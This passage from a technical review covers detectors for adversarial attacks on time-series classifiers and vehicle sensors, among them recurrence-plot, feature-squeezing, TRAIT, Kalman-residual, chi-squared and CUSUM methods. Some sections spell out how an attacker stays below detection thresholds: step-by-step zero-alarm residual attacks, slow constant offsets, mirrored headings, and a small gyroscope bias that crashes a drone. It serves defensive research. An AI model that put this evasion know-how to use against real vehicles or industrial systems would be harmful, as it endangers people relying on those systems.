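where μ and σ are the weighted mean and standard deviation of the surrounding seven-by-seven block and C = 1. In photographs, where pixel values go up to 255, a C of 1 does little more than prevent division by zero. In the plot of a z-normalised series, most distances are below 3. Unless the researchers rescaled the plot first, C would outweigh σ in smooth regions and the result would be roughly R − μ. The features would then mainly measure how rough the plot is at small scales. It is also unclear exactly which curve they fit. They call it a generalised Gaussian, which normally has a parameter for its shape, but describe the two parameters as the mean and the variance.

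For FGSM and BIM, Abdu-Aguye and Nandakumar used the same 85 attacked datasets as the 2020 study. They also generated attacks with PGD and a momentum version of BIM, all with ε = 0.1. The setting was gray-box, so the attacker didn't know about the detector. The recurrence-plot detector produced usable features on all 85 datasets and ranked ahead of the 2020 detector and random guessing against all four attacks.

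The paper reports only these ranks, not accuracies, detection rates or false alarm rates, so an engineer couldn't use it to estimate how many attacks a detector would miss. The researchers rank the detectors by accuracy on each dataset and average the ranks, so a detector that wins by half a percentage point everywhere gets the same rank as one that wins by 30 points. The 2020 detector's failure on 13 datasets may also have lowered its rank, depending on how the researchers counted those cases.

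Another comparison suggests that the two-dimensional image itself helps. Abdu-Aguye and Nandakumar applied standard texture measures to the recurrence plots. Some did about as well as the 2020 detector, and one did better. Their own features ranked above all of them.

Averaged over the datasets, the recurrence-plot features were 3.65 times as fast to compute as the 2020 features, and up to 7 times as fast in the best case. The advantage shrinks as series get longer because the plot grows with the square of the length. At 2,709 steps, the longest series tested, the plot has over seven million entries and the newer detector takes about 1.6 times as long as the old one. Length would be less of a problem on a stream, because only one row and one column of the distance table are new each time the window moves forward by one reading.

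Abdu-Aguye and Nandakumar also asked whether the detector can tell an attack from ordinary noise. For two datasets, BeetleFly and FiftyWords, they added random noise as strong as the attack and plotted the features of clean, attacked and noisy series in two dimensions. The noisy series formed a separate group, which the researchers take as confirmation that the method can differentiate noise from attacks. But the noisy series were also clearly separate from the clean ones, and a normalcy model, which is trained only on clean data, flags whatever is unlike that data. The detector would therefore probably flag the noisy series as attacks, even though their features differ from those of attacked series.

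In the same month as the recurrence-plot paper, Abdu-Aguye and Nandakumar (2023) wrote in *On the Effects of Filtering Methods on Adversarial Timeseries Data* that the detection methods proposed for time series "do not perform well and fail to generalize across attacks". They may not have meant to include their own recurrence-plot detector. Abdu-Aguye's thesis, *On Defensive Mechanisms against Adversarial Attacks on Deep Timeseries Classification* (2025), again reports that this detector outperforms earlier ones, and now gives an average speed-up of about five times. But the thesis cites the limitations of detection as the reason for turning to purification, which tries to repair the effects of a perturbation instead of raising an alarm.

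### Fourier and wavelet features

A wavelet transform shows roughly when each frequency occurs in a series, which a Fourier transform doesn't. The simplest kind, the Haar wavelet, splits each pair of neighbouring readings into their average and half their difference, then repeats this on the averages. A brief jolt therefore produces a large difference at one point in time.

*ReLATE+* (Kocal, Gungor and colleagues, 2025) uses both transforms. The Fourier transform is meant to catch changes spread over the whole series, and the wavelet transform is meant to catch brief ones. For each transform, the detector learns from clean training series how large a deviation is normal and flags any series whose score exceeds a high percentile. It then computes the share of series flagged in the incoming dataset under each transform and keeps the larger share. It classifies the dataset as clean if that share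 is below 13%, fully attacked if it is above 87%, and partially attacked if it is in between.

Kocal and colleagues tested this on six UEA datasets, mostly of human movement, with seven attacks each. The detector recognised 40 of the 42 fully attacked datasets. It classified the other two, Cricket and NATOPS under the DeepFool attack, as partially attacked. DeepFool looks for the smallest change that takes an input across the classifier's decision boundary, so it tends to alter the signal less than FGSM or BIM does.

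The paper gives inconsistent figures for the share of attacked NATOPS series that the detector flagged. The text gives around 50% for both transforms, but the results table gives 15.6%. On clean NATOPS data, the detector flagged 12.2%. If the table is right, attacking every series with DeepFool raised the number flagged only from 22 to 28 out of 180.

Five of the six clean datasets passed, with shares between 3.7% and 12.2%. The highest is just below the 13% cut-off, which the researchers chose using validation data from the same six datasets, so clean data from elsewhere could easily exceed it. The sixth dataset, BasicMotions, was classified as fully attacked because the Fourier detector flagged every clean series. It was also classified as fully attacked under all seven attacks, so those seven successes are not evidence that the method detects attacks. Excluding them leaves 33 successes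 out of 35. The result for clean BasicMotions data may itself be an error, because in the tests of partial attacks the Fourier detector flagged no BasicMotions series, even though some were clean and others attacked.

For those tests, Kocal and colleagues divided each dataset into five segments and attacked some of them at random. According to their table, the detector estimated the attacked share correctly in 26 of 30 cases. When they reduced the perturbation budget ε from 0.1 to 0.01, the Fourier detector flagged on average 53% to 58% of attacked series, depending on the attack, down from 82% to 84%. The wavelet detector flagged 43% to 45%, down from 90% to 93%. At the smaller budget, a fully attacked dataset would therefore typically look only partly attacked.

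*ReLATE+* uses the detection result to choose a classifier. If the data look attacked, a second model, trained on attacked examples, estimates which of two families the attack belongs to, and is right about 89% of the time. The system then searches a library of earlier tests for the most similar dataset and finds the three network types, out of 14, that did best on it under comparable conditions. It trains those three on the new data and keeps the best. On clean data, the chosen classifiers had an average accuracy of 93.5%, compared with 95.0% for the best of all 14, and the procedure saved roughly three quarters of the computing time. Because it still involves training networks, it suits an operator preparing a system better than a car responding to an attack.

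Judging whole datasets also hides short attacks. Suppose a car takes ten readings a second and treats a minute of overlapping 20-reading windows, 600 in all, as one dataset. Half a second of false readings touches 24 of those windows, so it can raise the flagged share by at most four percentage points. The flagged shares of the five clean datasets that passed already differ by more than eight points.

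### False alarms on a live stream

The two UCR detectors use ν = 0.1, which does little harm in a test where at least half the series are adversarial. On a stream with ten verdicts a second, the same setting would produce about 3,600 false alarms an hour. These would come in runs, because neighbouring windows share most of their readings, but the alarm would still be on for about six minutes of every hour.

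When the recordings are known to be clean, ν, the assumed share of outliers in the training data, can be set well below a tenth. Setting it to 0.001 would cut false alarms to about 36 an hour. But it would also widen the boundary, and the published ranks don't show how many attacks the detectors would still catch. Estimating a boundary that excludes one clean window in a thousand also takes thousands of clean windows, and ERing, one of the datasets in *ReLATE+*, has only 30 training series. A car can record far more, but the recordings would need to cover enough roads, weather and manoeuvres.

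The false alarm rate would also vary with the driving. Sample entropy uses a tolerance of 0.2 times the window's standard deviation. For the five steady satellite speeds in the earlier table, that is about 0.01 metres per second, so the measure responds mostly to sensor noise. In a window where the car brakes evenly from 27 metres per second to a standstill, the tolerance is about 1.6 metres per second, and an alternating perturbation of 0.05 metres per second would barely change the sample entropy. A detector could use a fixed tolerance in metres per second, but then a noisy stretch of clean data would look more suspicious than a quiet one.

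Some of the most practical attacks on vehicles don't change these features. Adding a constant to every reading in a window leaves the distances between readings the same, so the sample entropy and the recurrence plot don't change. Detrended fluctuation analysis removes the constant when it subtracts the mean. The detector could notice the offset only when it begins, while the window contains both true and false readings. If the attacker builds up an offset of 0.05 metres per second over a minute, the change within any two-second window is less than 0.002 metres per second, far below the noise.

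The mirrored turn in Aldeen and colleagues' satellite attacks is just as hard to detect. Reflecting a car's heading about its starting direction reverses the sign of every turn but preserves the distance between any two headings, so the sample entropy, the fluctuation measure and the recurrence plot do not change. A model of normal behavior that uses only the heading could not reliably catch this, even with other features of that signal, because turning left is also normal.

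## Detecting attacks from the behaviour of the classifier

A detector can also monitor the model that the attacker is trying to fool. BIM, for example, searches near the original series for an input that a particular network misclassifies. These detectors are based on the assumption that the network behaves unusually on such inputs. Its output may change when the input changes slightly, or its internal values may differ from those that clean inputs produce.

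This assumption fits computed perturbations better than spoofed sensors. For example, a classifier would probably respond to Aldeen and colleagues' mirrored turns as it would to real ones. Its output would be correct for the readings it received, so its behaviour wouldn't reveal the attack.

### Change the input and compare the answers

Xu, Evans and Qi (2017), in *Feature Squeezing*, remove detail from an image by reducing the number of colour levels or smoothing neighbouring pixels. They run the classifier on the original and on the "squeezed" version, and add up the differences between the two answers:

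s = Σ |g_c(x) − g_c(x_sq)|,

where g_c is the probability that the classifier gives to class c. Suppose an engine classifier gives "healthy" 90% and "faulty" 10%, but 20% and 80% after smoothing. The score is 0.7 + 0.7 = 1.4, and the highest possible score is 2. The detector tries several squeezers, keeps the highest score and flags the input if that exceeds a threshold. Xu and colleagues set the threshold so that at most 5% of clean images exceed it.

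Against eleven attacks, the best combinations of squeezers detected 98% of successful attacks on handwritten digits and about 85% on two collections of colour photographs. But on the photographs they detected only 21% and 43% of FGSM attacks, and 55% and 64% of BIM attacks. Time-series experiments usually use these two attacks.

Yang, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Characterizing Audio Adversarial Examples Using Temporal Dependency*, tested rounding on one-second speech commands. Their attack made a classifier output the attacker's chosen word 84% of the time. Rounding every sample to the nearest multiple of 256 cut this to 2.1%, while accuracy on clean commands fell only from 89.2% to 89.0%. Comparing the classifier's outputs before and after rounding would therefore probably have exposed nearly all of the successful attacks.

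However, the attack changed no sample by more than 5, about a fiftieth of the rounding step. Applying the same ratio to the usual ε = 0.1 on the UCR archive would mean rounding to multiples of about five standard deviations, which would set almost every reading to zero. A finer step would preserve the signal but would also leave more of the attack in place.

A detector that compares the classifier's answers before and after smoothing can miss a constant false offset. A moving average or a median filter leaves the offset unchanged, so the classifier will probably give the same answer for both series. Coda and colleagues' Fourier attack also largely evaded a detector of this general type.

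### Transcribe the first half twice

Speech is the kind of time series on which researchers have tested these detectors most. Yang and colleagues' main proposal, the temporal-dependency test, works on systems that turn speech into text:

1. Transcribe only the first part of the recording, usually half.
2. Transcribe the whole recording, and keep as much of the beginning as step 1 produced.
3. Compute the word error rate between the two texts, which is the number of substituted, missing and extra words divided by the number of words.
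4. Flag the recording if the error rate exceeds a threshold.

In one clean recording, transcribing only the first half gave "raps" where the full transcript had "rats". One word in six differed, an error rate of 0.17. An attacker had altered another recording so that it was transcribed as "this is an adversarial example", but its first half alone was transcribed as "thes on adequate". None of these three words matches "this is an", so the error rate is 1.

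The test's area under the ROC curve was 0.936 on one speech dataset and 0.930 on another. It also caught every example of a different attack, which hides commands in songs and targets a different speech recogniser. The test was not tuned to either attack, but both force a recogniser to output a phrase the attacker chose.

Akinwande, Cintas and colleagues (2020) object in *Identifying Audio Adversarial Examples via Anomalous Pattern Detection* that an attacker may need to change only one word. If the attacker changes "call the doctor" to "call the doorman" at the end of a sentence, the two versions of the first half could still match.

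The test is difficult to apply to vehicle sensors. DeepSpeech, the recogniser in the main experiments, reads a recording in both directions, so its transcript of the first half depends partly on the second half. This is probably one reason why cutting the recording breaks the attack. A model that uses only present and past readings gives the same outputs for the first half of a window whether or not it receives the rest, so the test would never find a difference. One could instead drop the oldest readings and check whether the latest output changes, but the speech results don't show how well that would work.

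Short windows are another problem. Yang and colleagues didn't run the test on the one-second commands because a single word has little temporal structure to check. Their longer recordings lasted about four seconds on average. Many sensor classifiers also give one label for a whole window, and that label can change without an attack, for example when a car starts to brake halfway through.

### Compare the network with earlier versions of itself

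A network changes during training, and engineers can save a copy of it after each pass through the training data. *From Pixels to Trajectory* (Gao, Peng and colleagues, 2025) uses these copies in a detector called TRAIT, which runs each new input through every copy and measures how far each output is from the final model's. These differences, plotted in training order, form a curve whose shape tends to differ between clean and attacked inputs.

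A small network compresses the curve to reduce noise. The detector then takes the Fourier transform, and a normalcy model checks whether the result is unusual. When the false alarm rate was set to 1% in a test on images, TRAIT detected 98% of BIM attacks with the transform and 43% without it.

TRAIT needs only a measure of the difference between two outputs, so it also works on forecasting models. Gao and colleagues tested it on an LSTM that forecasts temperatures in New Zealand from eight variables. With the false alarm rate again preset at 1%, it detected 96.5% of FGSM attacks and 95.5% of BIM attacks. These are the best published figures here for data close to a sensor stream, but the test set contained only 100 windows, so a false alarm rate of 1% amounts to one window. The attacks were also large, with ε = 0.2. The model's mean squared error of 0.0033 implies a typical forecast error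 of about 0.06, so if the inputs and forecasts share a scale, the attacker could move each reading by more than three times that error.

On recordings of spoken digits, TRAIT detected over 97% of attacks of six kinds, with a preset false alarm rate of 0.5%. Gao and colleagues also tried a newer attack that alters the rhythm and intonation of speech rather than adding a small perturbation, and TRAIT detected 95.7% of the successful examples at a false alarm rate of 1%. This is better evidence than most detectors have that the method can catch attacks its designers didn't have in mind. The 95.7% and the forecasting results are slightly below the 97% that Gao and colleagues claim for all scenarios.

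### Read the network's internal values

Each unit in a neural network passes a number, called its activation, to the next layer. Clean inputs of the same class tend to produce activations that cluster together within a layer. The network may label an attacked series "healthy engine" even though its activations lie some way from those of real healthy engines.

The simplest detector measures the distance from the new activations h to the nearest cluster:

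d² = min over c of (h − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ_c).

Here μ_c is the average for class c and Σ is the covariance of the clean activations, which accounts for how much each one normally varies. If two unrelated activations have standard deviations of 1 and 0.1, a deviation of 0.5 is unremarkable in the first but is five standard deviations in the second.

Local intrinsic dimensionality (LID) describes how clean examples are arranged around the new point. If r_1, …, r_k are the distances to its k nearest clean neighbours, from closest to farthest, the estimate is

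LID = −1 / [(1/k) · Σ ln(r_i / r_k)].

For distances of 1, 2, 3 and 4, this gives 1.7. For distances of 3.4, 3.6, 3.8 and 4.0, it gives 12.5, because the point has no close neighbours but several at nearly the same distance. A detector would treat the second point as more suspicious.

In 2018, Ma and colleagues proposed LID for detecting attacks. It performed poorly in a 2026 test on household electricity data, reported in *INTARG*. Its F1 score was 0.24 to 0.60 when the attacker didn't choose which time steps to attack, and 0.02 to 0.27 when the attacker did. A detector that always raises an alarm would score 0.18 if attacks covered a tenth of the time steps, and five of the 18 results for the selective attack were lower than that.

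*INTARG* says the scores are low because the detector flags many clean steps, though it still catches many attacks. This can't explain the lowest score, 0.018. With a tenth of the steps under attack, a detector with that score caught at most 9% of the attacks, even if it flagged every clean step.

Akinwande and colleagues instead look for a group of units whose activations are all unusually high. They first record a layer's activations for several hundred clean recordings. For each unit, they compute the share of clean activations that are higher than the new one. This share is the unit's p-value. They then look for the threshold α that gives the highest score. For any one threshold, the best group consists of all the units with p-values below it, so their formula reduces to

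score = N_α · ln(1/α),

where N_α is the number of those units. In a layer of 1,000 units, a typical clean recording has evenly spread p-values and scores about 370. If an attack pushes 100 units into their top 1%, the score is at least 100 × ln(100), or about 460.

For the best layer in each case, the area under the ROC curve was 0.973 and 0.982 on two datasets with DeepSpeech, but only 0.755 against a different attack on Lingvo, another speech recogniser. On one DeepSpeech dataset, the four layers scored 0.568, 0.038, 0.982 and 0.527. The score of 0.038 means that clean recordings almost always looked more suspicious than attacked ones.

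The method needs no attacked recordings to compute its scores, but an operator would need some to find out which layer works. The same layer was best on both DeepSpeech datasets, so the choice may carry over to new data for the same model, but a different layer was best for Lingvo.

### Train a detector on attacked series

If attacked examples are available, the obvious approach is to train a second classifier to recognise them. Teraoka and Tamura did this in 2021 on the UCR archive, in three settings described by Abdu-Aguye and Nandakumar. In the first, the detector has two classes, clean and attacked. In the second, it has a clean and an attacked version of every original class, so FordA would have four: healthy, faulty, attacked healthy and attacked faulty. The third combines the first two.

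The four-class version could be more useful in practice, because it would identify the faulty engine as well as the attack if the attacked classes follow the true labels. According to Abdu-Aguye and Nandakumar, Teraoka and Tamura reported higher accuracy in most cases than the 2020 detector based on complexity and chaos. The comparison favours them, because the 2020 detector had no attacked examples to learn from.

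A detector trained on attacks may perform poorly even on those attacks. Yang and colleagues trained an LSTM on clean and attacked speech as a baseline for their temporal-dependency test. The LSTM's area under the ROC curve was 0.712 on one dataset and 0.645 on the other, compared with 0.936 and 0.930 for the temporal-dependency test. The LSTM may have done worse because it had few recordings to learn from. Pialla and colleagues also trained a network on attacked series, and it did only somewhat better than guessing. An attacker can also train such a detector and use it to design an attack that evades it.

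### The cost on a live stream

The detectors differ in what an operator must prepare and in how much computation each window takes.

| Detector | Needed in advance | Work per window |
|---|---|---|
| Feature squeezing | Clean examples to set the threshold | One extra run of the classifier per squeezer |
| Temporal-dependency test | Clean recordings to set the threshold | One extra run on part of the recording |
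| TRAIT | Copies saved during training, clean examples | One run of each saved copy |
| Distance to class clusters | Averages and covariance of clean activations | One distance per class |
| Local intrinsic dimensionality | Stored clean activations | A search for the nearest neighbours |
| Activation scan | Stored clean activations, a choice of layer | A p-value for every unit, then a sort |
| Detector trained on attacks | Clean and attacked series | One run of the detector |

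Gao and colleagues put TRAIT's extra delay at 28.5% of the classifier's running time, but this assumes that all the saved copies run in parallel. In their timing test on images, one run took 0.47 milliseconds, so running the other 104 copies one after another would take about 49 milliseconds. That is fast enough to check ten windows a second, but not 100 a second, the rate at which an inertial unit takes readings. Running only the first ten copies would take about 5 milliseconds. On a similar image classifier, using only ten copies lowered the detection rate for FGSM from 98.3% to 95.9%.

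Storage can also be a burden. The DeepSpeech layer that worked best in the activation scan produces 327,680 activations for a recording cut to 80 steps, so storing the activations for 800 clean recordings takes about 262 million numbers. A vehicle model with shorter windows and smaller layers would need far fewer.

For most of these detectors, false alarms are a bigger obstacle than computing time. At ten windows a second, the 5% false-alarm rate that Xu and colleagues used would produce 1,800 false alarms an hour, compared with 360 at TRAIT's 1% rate.

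## Detecting attacks by predicting the next reading

A car moving steadily at 27 metres per second travels about 2.7 metres in a tenth of a second. If a satellite fix shows that it moved 10 metres in that time, the fix is almost certainly wrong. Akowuah and Kong call this kind of regularity a physical invariant, a property that always holds because the vehicle obeys physical laws.

Control engineers build detectors that predict each reading from the vehicle's estimated state and the commands to its motors or steering, then test the residual r, the difference between the actual reading and the prediction. This can expose false readings that look ordinary on their own. For example, mirrored readings from a turn look like a normal turn but do not match the steering commands.

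### The Kalman filter and its residual

The prediction usually comes from a Kalman filter like the one self-driving cars use for positioning. The filter predicts the vehicle's next state, such as its position and speed, and then corrects the prediction with each new reading.

Suppose the filter estimates that a car is 100 metres along a road, travelling at 27 metres per second. It predicts that the car will be at 102.7 metres a tenth of a second later. If the satellite receiver then reports 103.2 metres, the residual is 0.5 metres. With a gain of 0.2, the filter moves the position estimate by 0.1 metres, to 102.8 metres.

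With several sensors, the same calculation is

r(k) = y(k) − C x̂(k),

x̂(k+1) = F x̂(k) + G u(k) + L r(k).

Here x̂ is the predicted state, y the readings and u the commands. F describes how the state changes on its own, G how the commands change it, and C how the state determines the readings. The gain L sets how far the residual moves the predicted state.

### The chi-squared test

A residual of half a metre may be normal for a satellite receiver but enormous for a lane camera. The chi-squared test puts all the residuals on one scale:

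z = rᵀ Σ⁻¹ r,

where Σ is the covariance of the residuals on clean data. If the sensors' residuals are unrelated, z is the sum of their squares after dividing each by its standard deviation. Residuals of 1, 2 and 0.5 standard deviations give z = 1 + 4 + 0.25 = 5.25. The detector raises an alarm if z exceeds a threshold α.

If the clean residuals follow a normal distribution, z follows a chi-squared distribution whose average equals the number of sensors. For three sensors, a threshold of 12.838 gives a false alarm rate of 0.5%. (The earlier test for satellite fixes, with its threshold of 3.841, is the one-sensor version with a 5% false alarm rate.) At 10 readings a second, a 0.5% rate produces about 180 false alarms an hour. Reducing that to one an hour would require raising the threshold to about 23.8, which would also let larger attacks through.

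These calculated false alarm rates can be too low. In *Attack Detection using Time Series Foundation Models*, Anand, Nguyen and Pappas (2026) set a detector of this kind to a false alarm rate of 0.5% but measured 2.8%, even on a simple simulated system. At 10 readings a second, a 2.8% rate would mean about 1,000 false alarms an hour.

### The CUSUM test

The chi-squared test treats each step separately, so it can miss a small error that persists. The cumulative sum test, or CUSUM, adds up the evidence:

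S = max(0, S + z − b).

At each step, the detector adds z to S and subtracts a fixed amount b, but never lets S fall below zero. It raises an alarm when S exceeds its threshold τ and then resets S to zero.

Suppose an attacker holds z at 6, for instance by shifting all three sensors by 1.4 standard deviations. The chi-squared test never raises an alarm, because z stays below its threshold of 12.838. With b = 4 and τ = 20, the CUSUM's S grows by 2 at every step and first exceeds τ at the 11th, which triggers the alarm after 1.1 seconds. This CUSUM raises a false alarm at roughly one step in a thousand, or 30 to 40 times an hour, which in this example is less often than the chi-squared test.

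*Characterization of Model-Based Detectors for CPS Sensor Faults/Attacks* (Murguia and Ruths, 2017) proves that S stays bounded on clean data if b is larger than the average value of z, which equals the number of sensors. In a simulation with three sensors, setting b only 5% below this average made S grow without limit, so false alarms would have been inevitable. A very large b prevents this but hides small attacks. Once b is set, Murguia and Ruths choose τ by dividing the range of S into small intervals and computing the probability of moving from each interval to every other. They use these probabilities to calculate the average time until a false alarm.

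### How an attacker stays below the threshold

Murguia and Ruths consider an attacker who knows the model, the filter and the detector, and can read and replace every sensor's output. Such an attacker can avoid alarms completely:

1. Run a copy of the filter to find the next predicted readings, C x̂.
2. Choose a false residual s for which sᵀ Σ⁻¹ s is just below α.
3. Replace the true readings with C x̂ + s.
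4. Repeat from the filter's new estimate.

The detector subtracts C x̂ from the readings and is left with exactly s, so there is no alarm. Meanwhile, the filter adds L s to its estimate at every step. The error in that estimate, e = x − x̂, evolves as

e(k+1) = F e(k) − L s(k) + v(k),

where v is the random disturbance to the vehicle's motion. On clean data, the first term would be (F − LC) e(k), and the LC part pulls the estimate back towards the truth. It disappears under attack because the readings no longer depend on where the vehicle is.

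In the earlier satellite example, where the prediction is accurate to 5 centimetres and the fixes to 20 centimetres, the largest offset that passes the test moves the estimate by 2.4 centimetres. If the attacker adds that offset to each new prediction ten times a second, and no other sensor corrects the estimate, it drifts by 24 centimetres a second. After five seconds, every fix has passed the test and the estimate is 1.2 metres off.

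Against a CUSUM, the attacker can hold z at exactly b so that S stops growing. An attacker who also knows the current value of S can start with one large false residual that raises S to τ. Murguia and Ruths count the difficulty of learning S as a security advantage of the CUSUM, since S depends on the whole history of readings. But this protects only against the initial jump, because an attacker who never lets z exceed b doesn't need to know S.

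A lack of false alarms could reveal such an attack. If a detector normally raises 180 false alarms an hour, only about one in 400 two-minute periods will pass without one. The false residuals may also follow a pattern that noise would not. *Model-based Randomness Monitor for Stealthy Sensor Attacks* (2020) therefore checks whether the residuals still behave randomly, even when they are all below the threshold.

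A more careful attacker leaves the noise in place and adds only a small shift. *Cross-Layer Reliability Assessment of Learning-Enabled UAV Navigation through Adversarial Edge-Case Discovery* (2026) describes the general principle of keeping the distribution of the residuals within the region the detector accepts.

### How much damage each test allows

Murguia and Ruths prove an upper limit on the estimation error that a zero-alarm attack can cause in the long run:

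chi-squared: ‖e‖ ≤ M√α,  CUSUM: ‖e‖ ≤ M√b.

Here e is only the part of the error caused by the attack. M depends on the filter, the noise and how quickly the system recovers from a disturbance. It is the same for both tests, so the chi-squared limit is √(α/b) times the CUSUM limit. In the example above, the ratio is √(12.838/4), or about 1.8.

For two sensors and false alarm rates between 1% and 10%, Murguia and Ruths put the ratio at two or more, but their formula gives 1.5 to 2.1. They also simulated a chemical reactor with three sensors, tuning both tests to a false alarm rate of 2%. The ratio was 1.28 because they had chosen a fairly large b. The CUSUM still did better against an attacker who knows everything, but the gain was modest.

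The CUSUM's threshold τ doesn't appear in its long-run limit because the effect of the initial jump fades, but that jump can be large. With b = 4, τ = 20 and S at zero, a single z of 24 would trigger the chi-squared test but not the CUSUM. Running both tests would limit sudden jumps as well as persistent errors, but would also cause some extra false alarms.

These limits hold only for stable systems, in which disturbances die out on their own. If F describes an unstable system, the error can grow without bound and raise no alarm. Errors in a vehicle's position don't die out either, because an error in speed adds to the position error at every step and nothing in the laws of motion removes it. Murguia and Ruths's proof therefore gives no limit on how far a zero-alarm attack could shift a car's position estimate. The drift of 24 centimetres a second in the satellite example would continue until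 some other measurement corrected it.

### Replacing the physical model with a forecaster

An operator may not have a good model of the plant or vehicle, and an attacker who has one can use it to design the attack. Anand and colleagues therefore add a second detector based on TimesFM, a forecasting model that Google trained on billions of readings from many fields. They use TimesFM without retraining it, and it forecasts each sensor using only that sensor's recent readings and no model of the physics.

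In the first experiment, the detector collects 51 readings, then uses the next 20 to estimate the covariance of TimesFM's forecast errors. It then applies the chi-squared test to each new error. To keep false readings from influencing later forecasts, it adds a reading to its history only if there was no alarm, and even then it adds a mix of 80% reading and 20% forecast.

The test system is a simulated mass on a spring. One of its three sensors measures position, and the other two measure mixtures of position and speed. There is no friction and nothing disturbs the motion, so only sensor noise makes it hard to predict. For comparison, a standard detector uses the exact equations of motion. Its false alarm rate was 2.8%, while TimesFM's was 0.5%.

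#### Replayed readings

In a replay attack, the attacker records genuine readings and later plays them back in a loop to hide what the system is really doing. The attacker doesn't need to understand the system's physics. Anand and colleagues cite Stuxnet, malware that sabotaged industrial equipment, as a real example.

The replay attack used readings recorded from steps 50 to 70 and started on all three sensors at step 71. The TimesFM detector raised alarms from step 91 onwards, 20 steps after the attack began. The standard detector raised alarms only from step 91 to step 93, which an operator could easily dismiss as false.

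The delay probably comes from the recording. The mass completes one oscillation every 20.9 steps, so a 21-step recording initially matches the true readings almost perfectly, and there is little to detect until it repeats. A longer recording might give an attacker more time. At 10 readings a second, a 20-step delay would last two seconds, too long to catch many of the vehicle attacks described earlier in time.

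The detector's design may also contribute to the continuing alarms. It leaves flagged readings out of its history, so after an alarm it may keep forecasting from old data, which would make even true readings look wrong. This would help during an attack but could also prolong a false alarm.

#### Attacks designed against the standard detector

Anand and colleagues also derive the most damaging attack that raises the standard detector's alarm rate by no more than a chosen amount. The attacker adds

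a(k) = C ε(k) + δ(k)

to the readings, where ε is the error that the attack has already caused in the state estimate. The first term makes the readings agree with this wrong estimate, so that the existing error doesn't show up in the residual. The second term pushes the estimate further. The attacker fixes its size by setting δᵀ Σ⁻¹ δ to a small budget and chooses its direction to cause the largest possible error at the end of the attack.

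In the spring experiment the budget was 0.385, a shift of about 0.6 standard deviations across the three sensors together. This should raise the standard detector's alarm rate only from 0.5% to about 0.9%. Over the 20 steps of the attack, the expected number of alarms would rise from 0.1 to 0.2, a difference too small to notice. In the experiment, the standard detector behaved as it would on clean data, while the TimesFM detector caught the attack.

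The second experiment simulated a power grid with 14 nodes and 20 transmission lines, a common test case. The detectors used 34 measurements, taken 50 times a second. The standard detector used an extended Kalman filter, which handles nonlinear systems with straight-line approximations around the current estimate. This detector raised alarms only at the start of a replay attack and missed the stealthy attack. TimesFM raised alarms throughout the replay and detected the stealthy attack in every trial, though its false alarm rate was somewhat higher than intended.

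The timing in this experiment is unclear. The detector needs 110 steps to warm up and another 200 to estimate the covariance, yet the replay starts at step 71 and the stealthy attack at step 111. Either the step numbers don't include the preparation or the attacks took place during it.

#### Using the forecast in place of the reading

Once the detector has flagged an attack, the operator can feed TimesFM's forecast to the state estimator instead of the false reading. Anand and colleagues tried this on the spring with only one sensor, which the attacker controlled. Over 20 trials, the estimate was consistently more accurate than with the false readings. Methods that reconstruct the state from the remaining sensors can't work in this case because there are none. However, an undisturbed spring is easier to forecast than a car because it repeats the same motion forever, while a forecasting model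 can't predict when a driver will brake.

#### An attacker who knows about the forecaster

In these tests the attacker didn't know that the second detector existed. Anand and colleagues also tried an attacker who could submit readings to that detector and observe the result. This attacker started from the attack on the standard detector and improved it over 20 rounds, using small random changes to estimate which direction of change would help. The attack also had to keep the TimesFM detector's alarm rate within a limit.

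Across ten trials with one sensor, the average error in the estimated state was 0.007, compared with 0.637 for the attack that ignored TimesFM. The mass starts one unit from its resting position, so 0.637 is a large error, while 0.007 is smaller than the sensor noise.

Anand and colleagues conclude that the second detector severely limits an adaptive attacker, but the attacker they tested was weak. Twenty rounds is very few for a random search, and the researchers scaled each attack down until it met the alarm limit. The error may therefore be small only because the search missed better attacks. An attacker with a copy of TimesFM could compute gradients through it, as BIM does with a classifier. The researchers call the test preliminary, and they didn't test a vehicle.

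*Stealthy Perception-based Attacks on Unmanned Aerial Vehicles* (2023) suggests that combining two kinds of detector is not always enough to catch an attack. It considers a quadcopter with both a chi-squared detector and a learned one. The attacks altered camera images and other sensor readings together, pushing the drone well off course while evading both detectors.

### Tests on robots, drones and a model car

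Several groups have tried residual-based detectors on real vehicles. *Exploiting Physical Dynamics to Detect Actuator and Sensor Attacks in Mobile Robots* (2017) tested one on a Khepera, a small wheeled robot with three sensors. As long as at least one sensor was intact, the detector on average missed fewer than 1% of attacks and had a false alarm rate below 1%. It took at most 0.40 seconds on average to detect an attack. Because the method also uses the robot's motion, it can still work when two of the three sensors are under attack, which would defeat majority voting.

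#### SAVIOR

*SAVIOR* (Quinonez, Giraldo and colleagues, 2020) presents detectors for an Intel Aero drone and a self-driving model car. The drone's model has 12 equations for its position, speed, angles and rotation rates. The equations have the same form for every quadcopter, but values such as the moments of inertia and rotor thrust differ, so the researchers estimated the unknown ones from recorded flights. An extended Kalman filter then predicts the readings, and each sensor has its own CUSUM, which adds up the absolute residual |r| instead of z.

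In one example, the detector caught false satellite positions 0.2 seconds after the attack began. On the car, an attack on the camera shifted the lane line's apparent position by half a metre, and the detector raised an alarm after 0.1 seconds. The researchers injected the false readings through software, so these delays don't include the time a real spoofer would need to take over a sensor.

The SAVIOR paper compares its detector with an earlier one by Choi and colleagues, which uses linear equations and adds up residuals over a fixed window, three seconds in this comparison. On the drone, SAVIOR detected nearly all attacks with a false alarm rate below 2%, while the earlier detector had a false alarm rate of around 40% at a similar detection rate. A linear model is often wrong when a drone tilts sharply, so its threshold has to be high to avoid false alarms.

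The accuracy of the detector's model also matters when the attacker knows the detector. Quinonez and colleagues designed separate stealthy attacks against SAVIOR and an earlier detector, each falsifying the drone's altitude readings for 20 seconds. Neither detector caught the attack designed for it. The attacker could crash the drone when it used the earlier detector, but with SAVIOR's more accurate model, the altitude changed slowly and the drone recovered when the attack ended.

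In a simulation, a strong gust caused false alarms because the model did not account for wind and so predicted the drone's movement incorrectly. Adding a wind sensor to the model prevented the false alarms. SAVIOR used about 5% of the drone's processor time and 2% to 3% of the car's, so computing power is not much of an obstacle.

#### VIMU

Wang, Sun and colleagues (2025) showed in *VIMU* that this approach can miss small attacks. A drone's vibrations make its gyroscope readings noisy, so a CUSUM on |r| needs a large b to avoid false alarms. The large b let them crash the drone without triggering an alarm by adding only 0.04 radians per second (about 2 degrees per second) to the readings.

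A detector that adds up the absolute values of the residual r can miss a small constant bias. Suppose vibration makes r alternate between +0.10 and −0.10. An attacker who adds 0.04 changes these values to +0.14 and −0.06. The average of |r| stays at 0.10, so adding up absolute values does not detect the attack, even though the average of r rises from 0 to 0.04.

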